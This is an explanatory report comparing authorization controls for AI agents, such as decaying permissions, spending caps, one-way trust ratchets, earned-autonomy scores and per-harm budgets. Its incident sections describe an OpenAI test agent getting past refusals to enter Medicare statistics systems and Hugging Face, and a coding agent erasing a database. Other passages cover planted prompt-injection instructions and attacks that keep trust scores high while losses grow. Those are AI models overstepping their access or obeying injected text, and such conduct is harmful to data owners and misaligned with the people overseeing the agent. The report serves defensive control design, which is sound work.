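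The renewal rule defines which human acts restart the clock and how much authority they restore. Automatic replies and messages written by the agent shouldn't count. How much safety a check-in restores depends on what the person looks at, and frequent renewals can lead people to approve without reading, as they can with a cap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a research review, cautions against checkpoints that come too often. Bucci and colleagues warn that people may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions.

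### A step schedule for the refund agent

The UT Austin slides rank actions by their consequences: reading data, making changes that are easy to undo, sending emails and releasing software, and finally taking destructive or irreversible actions. A step schedule can withdraw permissions in roughly the opposite order. It should withdraw permission for irreversible actions first, because a supervisor who returns on Monday can correct a bad draft but may not be able to recover a payment.

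| Time since last check-in | On the refund weekend | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | Friday, 6 to 8 p.m. | Everything, including refunds of up to $200 |
| 2 to 6 hours | Friday, 8 p.m. to midnight | Nothing irreversible: it drafts refunds and emails for staff to release |
| 6 to 12 hours | Saturday, midnight to 6 a.m. | Read orders and tickets, but change nothing |
| More than 12 hours | From 6 a.m. on Saturday | Nothing until a person checks in |

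At 20 wrong refunds an hour, the agent that misread the returns policy pays out $6,000 before 8 p.m. instead of $189,000 over the weekend. It then drafts 80 more wrong refunds by midnight, which cost money only if the staff release them on Monday without reading them.

The schedule does much less against the faster fault, in which the agent pays $200 every two seconds. The agent can lose $720,000 during the two hours of full authority. Shortening the first step to ten minutes would still allow a loss of $60,000. A step schedule limits how long the agent can do damage but not how quickly, so it also needs a spending limit.

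It also delays legitimate work. Even when the agent is working properly, a customer who asks for a refund at 8:05 on Friday evening waits until Monday morning. The retailer could have somebody check in on Saturday and Sunday, but each check-in gives the agent another two hours of full authority, and someone has to work part of the weekend.

### How exponential decay becomes a cap

A schedule can shrink the agent's spending rate instead of removing types of action. Let r be the allowed rate, in dollars an hour, just after a check-in, and let it fall exponentially at rate k. After t hours the agent may spend at a rate of r × e^(−kt). Adding up the allowance from the check-in to time T gives

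total allowed by time T = (r/k) × (1 − e^(−kT)).

The second factor is always less than 1, so the total stays below r/k, however long the agent stays unattended. If the half-life is h hours, k is ln 2 / h. With an initial rate of $1,000 an hour and a two-hour half-life, k is about 0.347 and the ceiling is about $2,885. Half of that becomes available in the first two hours and about 94% in the first eight.

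An exponential schedule therefore includes a cumulative cap. The retailer could set the same ceiling with a plain session cap of $2,885. But a faulty agent could spend that full amount in the first minute, while the decaying rate releases only about $845 in the first hour and gives staff more time to react. The plain cap, though, keeps any unspent money available for a genuine refund on Sunday.

Whether a decay schedule also does that depends on what happens to unused allowance. If it carries over, an agent that sat idle until Sunday evening could spend almost the whole $2,885 at once. If it lapses, the agent can spend well under a cent an hour by then. Lapsing fits the purpose of trust decay better, because carrying over lets the agent do the most damage after two days in which nobody has checked on it.

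Other curves also cap the total if the area under them is finite. A rate that falls in a straight line from $1,000 an hour to zero over six hours allows $3,000. But a rate can keep falling toward zero and still allow an unlimited total. If the rate after t hours is $1,000/(1 + t), the total passes $4,000 during the weekend and grows without limit.

Real systems also update at intervals. If the enforcement point sets the allowance only at the start of each hour, the hourly amounts are $1,000, $707, $500 and so on, and the ceiling rises to about $3,414. A company that needs a strict limit of $2,885 should use the formula to calculate each hour's allowance.

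The ceiling applies to one unattended stretch. Each full renewal restarts the curve, so a person who approves every hour without looking lets a faulty agent spend $845 an hour, or about $53,000 over 63 hours.

### When only the per-action limit shrinks

Gradually reducing the maximum size of each refund doesn't cap the total refunded unless the number of refunds is also limited. A fixed per-refund limit has the same weakness. If the limit starts at L and falls exponentially at rate k, and the agent makes at most n refunds an hour, the total can reach about nL/k, which grows in proportion to n.

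A shrinking per-action limit caps the total an agent can pay out only if the enforcement point also limits the number of actions per hour. If the limit per refund starts at $200 and halves every two hours, an agent that makes 20 refunds an hour can pay out about $11,500 in total, while one that makes 1,800 an hour can pay out about $1.04 million.

### The precedent from contactless cards

Banks already use payment limits that reset when the customer proves their identity. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, meaning the customer must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a card and a PIN. Article 11 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a bank skip this for a contactless payment of up to €50 if the customer's earlier contactless payments since the last authentication either total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

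The European Banking Authority has clarified that only payments that went through count towards these limits, whereas AWS's session rules also count failed ones. Read literally, the value test lets the total exceed €150 because it adds up only previous payments. A customer who has spent exactly €150 can therefore make one more payment of €50. The cap rule for agents avoids this by including the proposed action in the sum.

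The contactless rule is good evidence that a limit linked to the last human check can work at a large scale, but its limit does not tighten with time. A card left unused for a month keeps whatever allowance it had. The rule is therefore a better precedent for a cumulative cap that a person renews than for permissions that shrink by the hour.

The UK has since dropped the fixed counters. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), its financial regulator, previously allowed contactless payments of up to £100 each and £300 in total, according to the FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale*. The FCA (2025) amended the article with effect from 19 March 2026. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that this removed the £100 limit and the PIN check after £300 or five taps, though banks didn't change their own limits straight away.

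Under the new rules, banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls can choose their own limits (law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). The test in the FCA's proposal was whether a payment posed a low risk of fraud, given factors such as the customer's normal spending (Linklaters, *FCA lays groundwork for scrapping contactless limit*).

The change weakens the case for fixed counters where a better check is available. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's past behaviour and ask for a PIN if it looks wrong. A retailer with a new refund agent has no such record, and the agent's wrong refunds look much like its correct ones. Until that changes, a fixed limit is a reasonable starting point for agents, even if UK banks no longer need one.

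### The precedent from login sessions

SP 800-63B, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits how long a person can stay logged in before proving their identity again. At the middle of its three assurance levels, the 2025 revision recommends a new login at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, it requires a new login at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity.

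A company that copied these rules for agents would have to restart the inactivity timer only when the person does something. An agent can call tools all night, so a timer that restarted with each call would never run out. The overall limit is easier to copy, because it expires regardless of activity.

Both precedents protect mainly against the wrong person using a card or an account. A PIN stops a thief because the thief doesn't know it. With a runaway agent, an authorized person granted the permissions and the agent is misusing them. The supervisor could enter her PIN correctly at midnight and restore the agent's full permissions without looking at any refunds. To catch a faulty agent, a check-in has to show her what the agent has done since the last one.

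Renewing permission is also more disruptive with agents. A shopper at the till can enter a PIN in seconds, and an office worker who comes back from lunch can log in again. But people use agents so that they don't have to be present. If the timer runs out at 2 a.m., somebody has to get out of bed or the work stops until morning.

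## Two rival views: narrow after risky events, or widen with a good record

Under a time-based rule, the refund agent loses its permissions at the same hour whether its night has been quiet or disastrous. Some designers would instead remove permissions when the agent does something that makes its remaining permissions more dangerous, such as reading confidential data. Others think an agent with a long record of good work should have more freedom. Neither group would restrict an agent just because its supervisor has been away for eight hours.

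### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

The Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, is a detailed design for narrowing an agent's access after risky events. Silverlock wrote it mainly to stop agents from leaking data. For leaks, what an agent has read matters more than how long it has been running. An agent may be able to send a customer database to a stranger within seconds of reading it, but it can run all weekend without leaking confidential data if it can't reach any.

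Before the agent starts, somebody writes a template for each type of task, listing the data the agent may read and the places it may send results. When a task begins, the system keeps only those permissions that the person or service behind the task also holds, then applies any limits set by the data's owners. The remaining permissions are the task's capability ceiling, which the agent can't negotiate to raise while it works.

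The operator also declares in advance which events are protected and which permissions the agent will lose after each one. When a protected event occurs, the Trust Ratchet removes those permissions from the whole task, including from any helpers the agent has started, and nothing later in the task can restore them.

The restriction has to take effect before the model sees the data, or the model could send the data out first. Suppose the agent requests a protected report. The harness receives the report but holds it back from the model. Every enforcement point then replaces the old permissions with the new ones, clears its stored decisions and confirms that it has done so. The harness also cancels outdated work, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. The harness gives the report to the model only after every confirmation has arrived, and keeps it blocked if one is missing or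 late.

Even a supervisor can't lift the restrictions on a running task, so an agent that needs a lost permission has to wait for a newly authorised task, which runs in isolation from the old one. If the protected data goes into the new task, the restrictions apply from the start unless an authorised process has lowered the data's classification.

Silverlock illustrates the design with a finance team's nightly agent, which compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance channel. The ceiling lasts ten minutes and also lets the agent contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions. The report counts as protected, so the ratchet closes the routes to the processor and the support desk before the model sees it. The agent can then only use the two ledgers and post the summary.

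One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness blocks the request, which it would have allowed before the report arrived. The network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination. The summary can't leak the history either, because its fixed format has totals and a status but no free text.

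### What a one-way rule blocks

The policy in the example also blocks legitimate queries. The agent can find an exception only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer use the support route that the template provided for exceptions. A genuine query has to wait for a new task. Silverlock admits that a broad policy will deny benign as well as malicious work, especially while a company's data categories are coarse. He suggests using those denials to improve the next template.

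*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar one-way rule in a system from Microsoft. Each tool has a security policy that includes a sensitivity level. The system records the highest sensitivity level of any data a session has touched and never lowers it. In one scenario, an agent reads confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to an outside cloud service. The system blocks the upload and ends the session.

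They checked every combination of 16 policies, which together covered 32 tools. The default mode requires every tool in a session to have clearance for the most sensitive data there, and it blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three. A looser mode, which mainly stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation, blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of groups of three. In both modes, the email policy conflicted with every other policy.

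These figures count combinations of policies, not tasks, so they don't show how often an agent would fail at real work. They also depend heavily on the catalogue. A company whose agents mostly use tools at one sensitivity level would see far fewer refusals. Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can recover from a needless block but not from a leak. That is a good argument for data, but a weaker one for an agent that reorders stock, where a blocked order may leave the shelves empty.

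*ChainCaps* (2026) describes a finer method that attaches restrictions to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could have gone. An agent that has read a secret file can therefore still send out a public one. A special token can also release restricted data. But a model often writes from everything in its context, and the system can't always trace a sentence to the data it came from. It then has to treat the sentence as if it drew on everything in the context, which brings back some of the overblocking.

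All these designs need somebody to name the risky events beforehand. The retailer would not have listed "somebody edits the returns page badly". It could list "refunds this session have reached $5,000" and remove the refund permission at that point, but this would just be a cumulative cap enforced by a ratchet.

### Progressive Trust

Companies usually give a new employee little authority at first and more after a few good months. In *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, Sato (2026) wants to treat agents the same way. He points out that an agent with 200 successful sessions may hold the same credential as one that started yesterday.

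His system gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1. They start at 0.5, and the system calculates them from a signed log that the agent can't alter.

| Score | What it measures | Half-life when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the system permits the actions the agent was confident about | 60 days |
| Judgment | Whether the agent asks people for help at the right moments | 45 days |
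| Effectiveness | How often the agent reaches its goal | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely the agent has to undo its own actions | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Whether the agent changes its approach after a refusal | 45 days |

The refund agent could score well on most of these during its bad weekend. Every refund is within the $200 limit, so the system permits it. The agent completes its work, never reverses a refund and has no refusals to adapt to. The scores mainly show whether an agent works smoothly within its rules, and the wrong refunds don't break any of them.

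If an agent asks for a decision that requires a person and nobody answers, the system counts this strongly against the agent in its judgment score, even though asking was the right thing to do and the agent can't control whether anyone is awake.

The system recommends giving an agent more authority only if all five of its scores meet their thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, and none is falling. The agent must also have had no strongly negative event in the last 30 days. A person then has to approve the increase, and companies can't switch this requirement off.

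The rules for reducing authority are less clear. The introduction allows a company to automate reductions after strongly negative events, but the detailed rules allow automation only for the mildest category of recommendation and require human approval for the more urgent ones. Under the detailed rules, an agent that did something alarming on Friday night could keep its authority until somebody approved the reduction on Monday.

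### What happens to a low score

Sato's scores fade towards the 0.5 baseline while an agent is idle, so that it can't rely forever on work it did last year. The gap between the score and the baseline must shrink by at least half in each half-life. The simplest curve that does this, for a starting score s and a half-life of H days, gives a score after t idle days of

0.5 + (s − 0.5) × 2^(−t/H).

An effectiveness score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after 30 idle days and 0.6 after 60. The same formula raises a score of 0.3 to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.45 after 60.

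Sato's text contradicts itself, because one clause forbids a score from rising without new evidence and another lets a score below the baseline rise towards it over time. Under the second clause, a company could restore most of a bad agent's standing by switching it off for two months, even if nobody had fixed it. A safer rule would let high scores fade but keep low scores where they are until the agent performs better.

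Fading doesn't remove authority by itself, but if a score falls far enough, the system recommends a review. In the draft's example, an agent sits idle for 45 days and its scores drop, but it keeps the higher authority it had earned.

The proposal is version 03 of Sato's draft, dated 5 September 2026. Sato submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

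### Amazon's tiers

AWS describes a more automatic version of earned autonomy, in which the system scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, for scores up to 40, where it can only read and list. From a score of 41 it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions. From 71 it can execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review. Above 90 it has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards.

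AWS sets a minimum score for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its total. Without this minimum, an agent that scored zero on safety and perfectly on everything else would total 80 and qualify for the second-highest tier, which AWS calls "Trusted".

Promotion takes longer because the score has to stay above the threshold for the whole 50-action window. The score must also be five points above the bottom of the new tier, which stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. But the delay depends on the number of actions, not time. The refund agent takes two and a half hours to complete 50 refunds at its normal pace, but only 100 seconds when it issues one every two seconds.

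Fifty good actions are also fairly weak evidence of reliability. If an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and the errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of completing 50 without a mistake.

AWS partly addresses this by slipping test cases with known correct answers into the agent's ordinary work. These cases can reveal a fault when no supervisor is present, provided that some of them resemble the fault. Employees' decisions also limit the agent's safety score, which can't exceed 70 if they reject 30% of the actions it proposes. AWS presents this as a design pattern and reports no results from using it.

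### Gradual declines

Many of these systems raise an agent's authority slowly and cut it quickly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested one such rule in a simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. The rule combined artificial signals for trust, stability and risk into a readiness score, and mapped the score to six levels of authority. An agent needed three good readings in a row to move up a level. If its readiness fell by more than 0.10 between two readings, the rule cut its authority at once.

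The rule worked well when the agent's condition collapsed suddenly. Over a 20-interval bad period, the agent had more authority than its readiness justified for an average of 0.8 intervals, compared with 9.8 under a rule that needed several readings to raise or lower the agent's authority.

When the same decline was gradual, the fast rule left the agent with too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 for the slower rule. The fast rule reacts only to a sharp drop, so readiness can fall by 0.09 at every reading without triggering it.

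Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, though they haven't tested it. AWS's tiers already work this way, since an agent drops a tier when its score falls far enough, however slowly. The simulation used no real agent and attached no permissions to its levels, but it shows that a rule described as "quick to restrict" may never restrict an agent.

### The conflict with trust decay

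Even if the refund agent works perfectly one weekend, the step schedule for trust decay removes all its permissions by 6 a.m. on Saturday, because it reduces the agent's authority the longer the agent runs. Under earned autonomy, each correct refund adds to the agent's record, so by Saturday morning it might qualify for more authority than it had when the supervisor left.

The two sides disagree about whether unreviewed work is evidence of reliability. If a system counts every completed refund as a success, a long unattended run looks like a strong record. A supporter of trust decay would reply that nobody knows yet whether those refunds were right.

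Much of the conflict disappears if the record includes only outcomes that a person or a reliable test has checked. An agent that runs alone all weekend then gains almost no trust until Monday, when the supervisor reviews its refunds and finds them correct. The clock for trust decay restarts at the same time.

### How a score can recover while losses grow

Many trust scores rise again after an agent misbehaves. In Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, a guide to a system for governing agents, each successful action adds 0.01 to a score that starts at 0.5, and each violation subtracts 0.05. Nomotic says this imbalance prevents an agent from building trust with easy actions and then using that trust to take a harmful one.

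But five successes cancel each violation. Suppose an agent issues one wrong refund of $200, answers five customer questions correctly, and repeats the pattern. Its score falls to 0.45 and returns to 0.5 each time. After 100 rounds, it has lost $20,000. At 20 actions an hour, this takes 30 hours, less than half of the unattended weekend. The score never falls below 0.45, well above the 0.3 level below which Nomotic requires human approval for every action.

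The example assumes each refund goes through and someone soon identifies it as wrong. Nomotic mostly uses "violation" to mean an action the system has refused, and a refused refund costs nothing. It also subtracts 0.05 when a person revokes an earlier approval, which is closer to the example. A separate penalty for changes in behaviour might catch the agent when the pattern begins.

A heavier penalty would slow the losses but not limit their total. If a success adds g to the score and a violation subtracts p, the score holds steady as long as violations make up no more than g/(g + p) of all actions. That share is one in six with Nomotic's numbers and would be one in 51 with a penalty of 0.50. At the higher penalty, the agent would need 5,000 successes to offset 100 violations, so it would take longer to lose the $20,000. The score also ignores the size of each action, so with Nomotic's numbers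 five answered questions can offset the penalty for a $200 loss or a $20,000 one.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a much slower recovery. Agents start with a trust score of 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. One anomaly takes an agent from 0.8 to 0.56, and it then needs 79 normal actions to return to 0.8. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so the agent can't make another payment until then.

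But at one action every two seconds, an agent could complete 100 rounds of one bad payment and 79 normal actions in about four and a half hours. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of their trust rules, and in every case the system isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies. Changing the recovery rate tenfold did not change how many anomalies it took, which suggests that there were no good actions between them.

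Their system combines the trust score with other controls. The sample policy gives an agent a 30-second permit for a single payment. The system also blocks dangerous combinations of permissions and checks whether details such as a payment's recipient come from a trusted source. With all of these controls in place, the success rate of planted instructions against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 33% to zero on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results come from one run of the test set, and they don't show how much the trust score contributed.

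### Budgets that never refill

In *The Chip Away Attack*, Nelson describes an attacker who alternates fake bills with real ones so that an agent's trust score keeps recovering while the account drains. His solution, a feature of a product he is promoting, is a session budget that only goes down. Each anomaly uses up part of the budget, and the session ends when none is left. The operator can't refill it, though each new session gets its own budget.

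As one commenter on Nelson's post points out, this stops the pattern only if the system recognises the bad actions. The commenter adds that a badly tuned detector might mistake a hotel-booking agent with many legitimate steps for an attacker. A cumulative exposure cap doesn't need to recognise bad actions because it counts every action.

The table compares the controls over the same 600 actions, including 100 wrong refunds of $200. The one-way budget allows ten violations.

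| Control | Loss if the system spots every wrong refund at once | Loss if it spots none |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable score | $20,000, with the score unchanged | $20,000, with the score at its maximum |
| One-way budget of ten violations | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| $5,000 cap on all refunds | At most $5,000 | At most $5,000 |

The right-hand column is closer to the original Friday evening, when the agent misread the returns page and nobody noticed. If Nomotic's system had counted each completed refund as a success, the agent's score would have reached its maximum of 1 at 8:30 p.m., after 50 wrong refunds totaling $7,500.

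The cap's weakness is that correct refunds also count toward it. If a company owed customers $25,000 over the weekend, a $5,000 cap would stop most of those payments, while a one-way budget of violations would not restrict them. A company with a good detector therefore has a reason to use both, with a cap large enough for ordinary work and a smaller allowance for detected violations.

### Narrowing within a session and widening between sessions

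Narrowing and earned autonomy can work together if they operate at different times. During a session, permissions only shrink, whether because time has passed, a protected event has occurred or a budget has been spent. Between sessions, people review the record and decide how much authority the agent should have at the start of the next one.

Silverlock's design already includes this division. A process called the Grant Review Loop searches past activity for permissions that successful tasks never used and for refusals that coincided with failed work. It then sends recommended changes to the person responsible for the template, and any approved change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that these patterns can mislead, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. The IETF's announcement of Sato's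 draft makes a similar distinction. Progressive Trust measures behaviour across sessions, and a separate protocol governs what an agent does within one.

A good record can also determine the size of a cap. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while those with high reputations work with minimal intervention. Taking "minimal" to mean no cap would be risky, because a company would then have no limit on its losses from the agents its staff were least likely to be watching.

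The retailer could instead start the refund agent with $5,000 a weekend. If the supervisor checks a sample of refunds each Monday and finds no errors for two months, she could raise the next weekend's cap to $6,000. The clock would still run during that weekend, and nothing the agent did could raise the cap further. If she found a batch of wrong refunds, she could lower the cap before the next session.

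Progressive Trust requires at least 20 sessions before a recommendation. If each session is a ten-minute task, an agent working without breaks can meet that minimum in less than three and a half hours. If the system raised its authority automatically, the agent could gain new powers several times in one night. Sato's requirement for human approval prevents this, as would a limit of one increase a month.

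A record can also go out of date. AWS notes that an accurate agent may become unreliable overnight because someone has changed its instructions or updated its model. In AWS's pattern, any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a new round of tests, including hostile ones with planted instructions and requests to leak data. A single unauthorised tool call in the hostile tests blocks the release.

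## Whether harm can be counted against one budget

A cumulative cap's guarantee covers only the losses that the enforcement point counts. A refund is easy to count because the request includes the amount. A request to delete a file, email a customer's record or open a page on another organisation's server includes no amount, so it adds nothing to the running total, however much damage it does. A sceptic can accept the proof and still object that the cap limits only the loss of money, which a company can replace, and not irreversible harm.

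### Two intrusions with no price

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicines in Australia. The agent was refused some of the data it asked for. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it bypassed the refusals on 18 June and reached the systems behind a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files there and wrote files to an internal server. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that it copied non-public statistics and internal files, but that the data was aggregated. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

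A money cap would have had nothing to count, because the agent didn't buy or pay for anything and the consequences came later. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. In November the government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents, and announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

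In July 2026, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Infobae reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic then searched hundreds of millions of its own conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A company can add up the cost of such a search only after it ends, which is too late for a check that has to run before each action.

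OpenAI responded by improving detection. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales within 48 hours of another unauthorised access. An alarm helps people notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do before somebody responds.

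### Assigning prices

The simplest reply is to assign every action a dollar amount, even a rough one. The retailer could count $50 against the refund agent's $5,000 cap for each customer record the agent sends outside the company. An agent that had paid no refunds could then disclose at most 100 records.

If a disclosed record actually costs the retailer $500, those 100 records cost $50,000 while the counter shows $5,000. More generally, if no action costs more than k times its assigned price, the real loss can't exceed k × B, where B is the cap. The cap therefore still limits the loss when prices are too low, as long as somebody can put a limit on how far they fall short. If a harmful action is priced at zero, no value of k is large enough.

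Adding up fixed harm values for each action can also give the wrong total. Deleting one of two backups may do almost no harm, while deleting the second may close the business. Leaking a first record may trigger a legal duty to investigate and notify people, while leaking a fiftieth may add little harm. A fixed value per action can't represent either pattern, so the value would have to depend on what the agent has already done and on the state of the systems it is changing.

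Insurance is one source of prices. In *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, a column about advertising agents, Popov notes that the reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. The fee for a guarantee is a market price for one carefully defined failure. Popov adds that the guarantee only changes who bears the loss, so the buyer still needs a limit on spending.

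An insurer's fee also reflects what the insured company stands to lose. In the Medicare case, much of the harm fell on a government agency that had no say in how OpenAI valued that harm. A company that prices intrusions by its own expected legal bill will set the price too low to account for harm to others.

### An allowance for actions nobody can undo

Another option is to count irreversible actions without pricing them. *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends a separate account for actions because an agent's token use is a poor guide to the damage it does. The account has four classes.

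| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free | Reasoning without tools, reads in a sandbox, previews |
| Cheap | Changes to the agent's own data that it can undo |
| Expensive | Payments, messages to customers, changes to official records |
| One-way | Deleting a record with no trace left, dispatching a courier, an email that someone has read |

Under this scheme, the enforcement point limits the expected number of irreversible actions in the rest of the session. A sandboxed search can go ahead even when the compute budget is almost empty. The post has no measurements of how well this works.

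The classes are hard to apply. An email to a customer belongs to the expensive class when the agent sends it and to the one-way class once the customer reads it, but the enforcement point has to decide before either happens. If it treats every email as one-way, a customer-service agent will use up a small allowance within minutes. The retailer could avoid this by holding outgoing emails for half an hour so that staff can still cancel them.

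A count of actions also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A coding agent erased PocketOS's database and backups with a single command, so even an allowance of one such action would not have prevented the loss. The allowance for the most harmful actions has to be zero, so a person must approve each one.

Reading is the biggest gap. Once an agent's operator has seen a confidential file, that can't be undone, yet the only reads tianpan.co classifies are sandboxed ones, and it has no obvious place for reading another organisation's server. Its scheme would probably have counted heavily the files that OpenAI's agent wrote to the Medicare system, but it might not have counted the copying.

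### Separate budgets for separate harms

With a single budget, the agent can trade one harm for another. If the retailer's customers ask for few refunds one weekend, more of the $5,000 is left for leaked records, counted at $50 each. The retailer probably didn't intend to tolerate more leaks when refunds are low.

Separate budgets prevent this trade. Each kind of harm j has its own cap Bⱼ, and the enforcement point allows an action only if

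Sⱼ + Rⱼ + vⱼ ≤ Bⱼ for every j,

where S, R and v are the amounts spent, reserved and proposed, as in the ordinary cap rule. The units can differ. The refund agent might have $5,000 for refunds, 200 for emails, five for records sent outside and zero for deletions. An email that contains a customer's record uses up part of two budgets, and either can block it.

This removes the need to measure all harms in a common unit, but somebody still has to list the harms and set a limit for each. A harm that nobody lists has no limit. For example, the retailer probably would not have thought to include "entering a server after its owner refuses access".

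*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT systems, similarly proposes giving each level of autonomy its own tools for reading and for making changes, its own execution budgets and its own duties to reverse failed changes. The survey found comparatively strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less about agents that change live systems. Companies therefore have the least evidence for setting budgets for changes to live systems, where budgets matter most.

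### A pooled budget that missed every attack

Some mathematics supports the case for separate budgets. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection by examining each field of a tool call separately. A payment request, for example, has an amount and an account number. Text in an email may reasonably determine the amount, but hidden text in the same email should never change the account that receives the money.

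They sort fields by role. A "target" field says where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, while a "content" field holds material such as the body of an email. A field is violated if outside text changes it against the user's wishes. Let pᵣ be the share of fields with role r and V(r) the share of those fields in which a violation gets through. The overall violation rate is the sum of pᵣ × V(r) across all roles. If a pooled budget keeps that sum at or below α, the only guarantee for one role is

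V(r) ≤ α / pᵣ.

Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in their data, so a pooled budget of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of target fields, and the protection would be weaker still for rarer roles.

They tested this on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, using the attack benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The clearest failure came with GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent. The overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within the pooled budget of 10%, but the control let through every attacked target field. With a separate budget for each role, no target violations got through.

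The failure was less extreme on AgentDojo. Under a 10% pooled budget, violations got through in 10.5% of target fields for GPT-4o and 0% to 8.7% for the other models.

On average across the six models, separate budgets also blocked much more legitimate work. A controller can reject a suspicious call or replace the suspicious value with one from a trusted source.

| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if it rejects calls | Tasks completed if it replaces values |
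|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Pooled budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Separate budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Rahman and colleagues replayed recordings instead of running the agents again, so the agents had no chance to try another route after a refusal. Real completion rates could be higher.

The method depends on a score that estimates how much outside text has influenced each field. The version a company could use ranks a violated target field above a clean one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the attacker's exact text no longer appeared in the material the agent read, a score of this kind fell to 39%, worse than guessing. Recalibrating the thresholds still kept violations down to 0.04%, but only by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

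Calibration also needs examples, and rare harms have few. No model had more than 22 credential fields, such as passwords, in any calibration set, but certifying a 1% violation rate for credentials with high confidence would take about 300.

These budgets limit a rate, while an exposure cap limits a total. A 1% violation rate means one bad action in 100 actions, but 1,080 bad refunds in the faster weekend fault, which issued 108,000. The study is good evidence against pooling different harms, but it doesn't show that separate caps on totals would have the same effect on attacks or on legitimate work.

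### A running budget of risk scores

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, test something closer to an exposure cap. Their system, TAS, gives each workflow a budget of 20 risk points and deducts points for every step. Before a step runs, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action and scores them. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the highest scores, and compares the result with the remaining budget.

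If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the step runs. If it equals the remaining budget, the step runs and the workflow then ends. If it is higher, TAS rejects the step, returns to the previous state and has the agent choose another action. After several failed attempts, typically three, TAS gives a safe standard reply and stops.

The estimate works like the reservation in a dollar cap, except that a dollar reservation has to be at least as large as the possible loss. TAS reserves an average of bad outcomes, so an outcome worse than that average can push the total past 20.

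Pan and colleagues used Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, to compare agents protected by TAS with undefended agents, running both on Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. On average, TAS reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request from 77% to 45%. The rate fell from 49% to 30% for instructions hidden in material the agent read, and from 85% to 35% for attacks that use a planted trigger. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 62% without TAS to 64% with it.

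The improvement on AgentDojo was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5.2, which was already fairly resistant. For GPT-4o, attack success fell from 47.5% to 3.9% and task success rose from 57% to 63%. For GPT-5.2, attack success fell from 6.8% to 1.4% and task success barely changed. TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly for the sampling.

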